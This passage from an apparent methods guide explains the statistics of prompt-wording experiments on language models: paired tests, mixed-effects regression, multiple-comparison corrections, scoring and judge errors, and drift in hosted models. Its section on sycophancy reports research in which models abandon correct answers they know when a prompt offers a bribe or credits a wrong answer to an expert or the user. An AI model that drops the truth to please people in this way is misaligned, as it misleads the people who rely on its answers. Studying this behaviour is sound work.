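A value this large would come up by chance about once in a thousand tests ($p \approx 0.001$). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 5 to 20 points. A test that ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of questions would lose information. If the totals were 90 and 115 correct, it would give $p \approx 0.012$.

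With several replies per question, the experimenter can compare each question's share of correct replies under each condition and test whether the average change across questions differs from zero. Treating each reply as a separate question would overstate the evidence. Running the same test on the share of wrong replies shows whether the suffix also adds errors.

The p-value applies to the 200 questions tested. It extends to a wider set of questions only if the 200 are a random sample of that set, which screened and hand-picked questions rarely are. It doesn't extend to other wordings of the suffix or other models, because the test included only one of each and so couldn't measure how much the effect varies between them.

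### Sycophancy in models that know the answer

In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) used a test with a knowledge screen to study sycophancy in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer under social pressure. Each prompt offered the correct answer and a plausible wrong one, and the researchers measured which one the model assigned a higher probability.

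They kept a question for a given model only if the model preferred the correct answer under a neutral prompt and produced that answer at least once in 20 free replies. One in 20 is a lenient standard, but the leniency made little difference, because the median question that passed had 19 correct replies and only 6.6% had just one.

The researchers then added one of 13 texts to the prompt. Eight endorsed the wrong answer by attributing it to an expert, a stranger, a majority or the user, or by offering a bribe. The other five described a social setting, such as the user being a professor, without endorsing an answer. The texts that endorsed the wrong answer flipped 17–55% of the correct answers. Each of the other five flipped less than 1%, so the social setting alone can't explain the flips. These five texts are better controls than a sentence about plant cells because they keep most of the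 original text and remove only the endorsement.

How often a model flips depends on how strongly it preferred the truth and on how far the text pushed it. Let $S_0 = \ln P(\text{correct}) - \ln P(\text{wrong})$ under the neutral prompt, let $S_t$ be the same quantity under pressure, and let $\Delta S = S_t - S_0$. The answer flips when $S_0$ is positive and $S_t$ is negative. For a base model and its tuned version,

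$$S_t^{\text{tuned}} - S_t^{\text{base}} = \left(S_0^{\text{tuned}} - S_0^{\text{base}}\right) + \left(\Delta S^{\text{tuned}} - \Delta S^{\text{base}}\right)$$

The first bracket had a median of +10.75, so the tuned models started out favoring the true answer much more strongly. The second had a median of −2.67, so pressure also shifted their margins further. Much of that second difference reflects scale, because the tuned models' margins varied about 3.9 times as widely. After De Marez and colleagues divided each model's shifts by the spread of its own margins, they no longer found a reliable difference in sensitivity. Overall, tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%.

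A study of suffixes can use the same split, with "answer" and "withhold" in place of "correct" and "wrong". As in the worked example at the start, equal shifts in log-odds can produce very different gains in attempt rate, so someone who compares only the attempt rates of two models could wrongly conclude that the suffix works on one and not the other.

The 7-point benefit of tuning is well supported across questions but less certain across models. Resampling questions gave a 95% interval of 5.2 to 8.9 points, but treating the 23 pairs of base and tuned models as the sample did not rule out zero. Under each model's most damaging text, tuning helped in 17 pairs and hurt in six, five of which were models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

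In their data, tuning recovered 327 answers that the base models had lost under bribery, but it lost 301 that they had kept. McNemar's statistic is $26^2/628 \approx 1.1$, which gives $p \approx 0.3$. Even this overstates the evidence that tuning helped, because the study's 28,704 comparisons involve only 87 different questions and are far from independent.

### Extending the result to other questions, wordings and models

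To make a claim about suffixes of a certain kind, an experimenter has to treat the wordings as a sample, just like the questions. A mixed-effects logistic regression does this for several factors at once. For question $q$, added text $w$ and language model $m$,

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = \alpha + \beta x_w + u_q + v_w + t_m + x_w (b_q + c_m)$$

Here $x_w$ is 1 if the text is a paraphrase of the suffix and 0 if it is a neutral sentence, so $\beta$ is the average effect of the suffix in log-odds. The terms $u_q$, $v_w$ and $t_m$ allow for easy questions, helpful texts and strong models. The terms $b_q$ and $c_m$ let the effect of the suffix itself differ between questions and models. The regression treats each of these five as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and estimates how widely it varies. (With repeated replies, it also needs a term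 for each combination of question and model.)

The variation across models can matter more than the average effect. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $c_m$ has a standard deviation of 1, the suffix would lower accuracy in about 31% of models, even though it helps on average.

Analyses often leave out $b_q$ and $c_m$. For example, the baseline regression in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has a random term for each item and each participant, and counts each language model as one participant. Terms like these let models differ in overall accuracy but not in how they respond to a prompt. Used alone, they can make an effect of prompt type look more certain than it is.

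The earlier paired test shows what a change of wording can do to the uncertainty. Its gain of 12.5 points had a standard error of about 3.6. Suppose the true effect varies between paraphrases of the suffix with a standard deviation of 6 points. For a claim about paraphrases in general, the standard error from one wording is then

$$\sqrt{3.6^2 + 6^2} \approx 7.0$$

The 95% interval now runs from about −1 to 26 points. More questions would shrink the 3.6 but not the 6. Nine paraphrases would reduce the 6 to $6/\sqrt{9} = 2$ and narrow the interval to about 4–21 points.

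Messing found this problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies. The target value was an average over 15 combinations of judge and prompt. When one language model with one prompt judged samples of 2,000 comparisons, the nominal 95% interval contained that value only 78% of the time. Smaller samples had better coverage because their intervals were wide enough to include the target value despite the bias of a single prompt and judge.

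*New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of questions from which the set came. NIST recommends mixed models for estimating generalized accuracy and illustrates them with results from 22 language models. Two language models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

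When a study can make many model calls, repeating the same prompt improves an estimate of average accuracy less than adding questions or wordings. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, asking the same question three times in the same words gave estimates with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a design that used the calls for more questions and then more wordings. A study of withheld facts still needs repeats when it screens for facts the model knows, because one reply is weak evidence of whether the model knows the answer to a particular question.

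With only three or four language models, the regression can't estimate $c_m$ well, so it is better to report each model separately and make no claim about models in general. Messing similarly treats models as deliberate choices rather than random draws.

### Trying many suffixes

An experimenter who tries 20 suffixes that have no effect, testing each at the 0.05 level, has a 64% chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 level by the number of tests. The suffix in the worked example, with $p \approx 0.001$, passes the corrected threshold of 0.0025 for 20 suffixes but fails the threshold of 0.0005 for 100. The number of tests has to include suffixes the experimenter tried informally and dropped.

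Correcting the p-value doesn't correct the size of the effect. If $K$ suffixes are equally good and chance gives each measured gain a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best one will appear better than it is by an average of

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1, \ldots, Z_K)] \cdot \sigma$$

where the $Z$s are independent standard normal variables. For $K = 20$ and $\sigma = 3.6$ points, this is about 6.7 points. Messing uses the formula to estimate how much a developer gains by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best score, as reportedly happened with 27 private versions of Llama 4.

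Held-out questions solve both problems if the experimenter chooses one suffix before looking at them. They should also cover different subjects from the first set, since a suffix selected on questions about bands may work because of something specific to bands.

### Question templates that reverse the result

Fouilhé and colleagues also varied the question, again on all 31 models. They followed the false statement about a country's capital with five different templates, including a direct question, the unfinished sentence "The capital of Poland is" and the same sentence beginning with "Of course". For each model, they measured how often the true capital was more probable than the false one.

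| Models | Largest difference between templates, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 6.6–16.4 |
| Pythia | 22.6–89.8 |
| Qwen3, tuned | up to 95.0 |
| Ministral 3, all versions | up to 82.4 |

The tuned version of Qwen3 14B never preferred the true capital with the direct question. It did so 71% of the time with the unfinished sentence and 95% of the time with "Of course". Someone who used only one template could therefore conclude that the model always follows its context, or that it almost never does, depending on the template.

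This is surprising because the effect was the opposite in the earlier experiments on GPT-2. There, repeating the form of a false sentence made the model more likely to copy it, and asking a question made it more likely to state the fact. Here the unfinished sentence repeats the false one word for word, yet Qwen3 preferred the true capital far more often than it did with the question.

The templates do not all mean the same thing, though. "Of course" suggests that the answer is common knowledge, which favours Warsaw over London. The 95-point swing therefore partly reflects differences in meaning, not just sensitivity to harmless paraphrase. The swing is also between a remembered fact and a stated falsehood, so it does not show how often wording changes an answer when the prompt contains no falsehood.

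The researchers checked whether the models could recall the facts without the false statement. Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any book's author in the test, so when they repeated a false author, they weren't overriding a fact they knew. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more of the capitals and official languages right, so their answers there reflect competition between the false statement and facts they mostly knew. This check applies to whole categories, and screening each question for each model would be stricter.

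The effect of tuning differed between model families. In Qwen3, tuning lowered the share of remembered answers by 12.7 points on average, while in Ministral 3 instruction tuning raised it by 20.9. The tuned models received plain text without their chat templates so that every model had identical input, but people normally use tuned models with the templates. De Marez and colleagues gave each chat model its normal format, which is more realistic but makes it harder to separate the effect of training from that of the template. Running the tuned models with and without their templates would show how much the template contributes.

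### How much of the effect comes from scoring?

Some researchers think that the wording effects reported in earlier studies come mostly from how the replies were scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. It scored the replies with the usual automatic methods, such as comparing the probabilities of the answer letters, and then with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

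On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When a judge scored the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Using a judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, where the automatic method already recognised equivalent expressions, both kinds of scoring were similarly stable.

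Messing's MMLU data support this argument. Four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. A fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies reached the length limit. Messing excluded this wording from the analysis, but counting its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The prefill study described earlier found a similar effect when Llama could identify the right letter but opened its reply with other words.

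But a model's average accuracy can stay stable across templates while its results on individual questions change. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's replies to 50 questions. GPT-4.1 mini was right under some templates and wrong under others on 12% of the SimpleQA questions, and Gemma 2 was on 48% of the GPQA questions. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain these changes. Questions that a model always gets wrong also count as stable, so the 12% may be a large share of the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 mini gets right under at least one template.

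Hua and colleagues take the high agreement as evidence that wording has minimal influence. That is fair for comparing models' overall scores, but a study of withheld facts is about individual questions, where the same data show that wording still matters.

Rigid scoring doesn't explain the sycophancy results either. De Marez and colleagues scored all 13 texts the same way, yet the ones that endorsed no answer flipped almost no answers. Rigid scoring also seems unlikely to explain the reversals in Qwen3, because Fouilhé and colleagues compared the probabilities of two named cities, and estimates of remembered answers based on generated text correlated at 0.98 with those based on probabilities. It could more plausibly explain the results for the unrelated prompts of Batorski and colleagues, given their low baselines and the role of format.

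Hua and colleagues rephrased the task while trying to keep its content the same, whereas a suffix such as "give your best guess" is meant to change what the model does. Stable results across equivalent templates are therefore not evidence that such a suffix has no effect. They do suggest that paraphrases of one suffix may agree well once the scoring is sound, which an experimenter can check from the estimated spread of $v_w$.

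### Errors by the judge

Using a language model as the judge removes one source of error and introduces another. Suppose the judge accepts a share $s$ of correct replies and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is $p$, the measured accuracy is

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

When a judge accepts a fraction $s$ of correct replies and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, and both rates are the same with and without the suffix, the measured effect is the true effect multiplied by $s - f$. If the rates differ between conditions, the judge's errors can create an apparent effect where there is none. For example, suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in both conditions and the judge accepts 98% of correct replies. If the judge accepts 4% of wrong answers in short replies but 12% in long, confident ones, a suffix that only makes replies longer and more confident will appear to raise accuracy from 51% to 55%.

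When a language model judges the answers, the wording of its own prompt can also affect the results. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how grading instructions with the same intended meaning can lead to judgments different enough to reverse a comparison between two models. *JudgeSense* (2026) provides 880 items, each with two versions of the grading instruction. It points out that a judge's verdicts also vary when the prompt is identical, so an experimenter has to subtract that variation before attributing a difference to the wording.

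How much the choice of judge matters depends on the task. When judges rated whether replies were safe, Messing found that differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the instruction accounted for less than 0.5%. Checking a reply against a known answer is much easier, and when Hua and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by less than one point. Open-ended factual questions probably fall between these two cases, especially when a reply hedges or names several possible answers.

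*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) suggests checking the judge directly by changing a reply so that the verdict should change, then making other changes that shouldn't affect it, such as a new layout, a paraphrase or a different length. People should also label a random sample of replies from each condition without knowing which prompt produced them. The experimenter needs the judge's error rates with and without the suffix, not just its overall agreement with these labels, because a difference in error rates can be mistaken for an effect of wording.

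### Hosted models that change during a test

Developers can update a hosted model, its hidden system prompt or the software that runs it without changing the name that customers use. If an experimenter sends the plain prompts on Monday and the prompts with the suffix on Friday, any change caused by an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the suffix. Sending the prompts for all conditions in random order over the same period prevents this, because an update then affects every condition about equally.

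The experimenter should also request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and record the settings and the time of each reply. Repeating a fixed set of prompts at the beginning, middle and end of the test can reveal a change in the model, though small differences between these runs can occur without an update. Messing cites work in which computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary with a standard deviation of up to nine points, even at temperature 0.

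Random order protects a comparison within one test, but it doesn't help researchers repeat the test months later, when the model may no longer exist. If the test includes at least one model with downloadable weights, other researchers can rerun that model unchanged.
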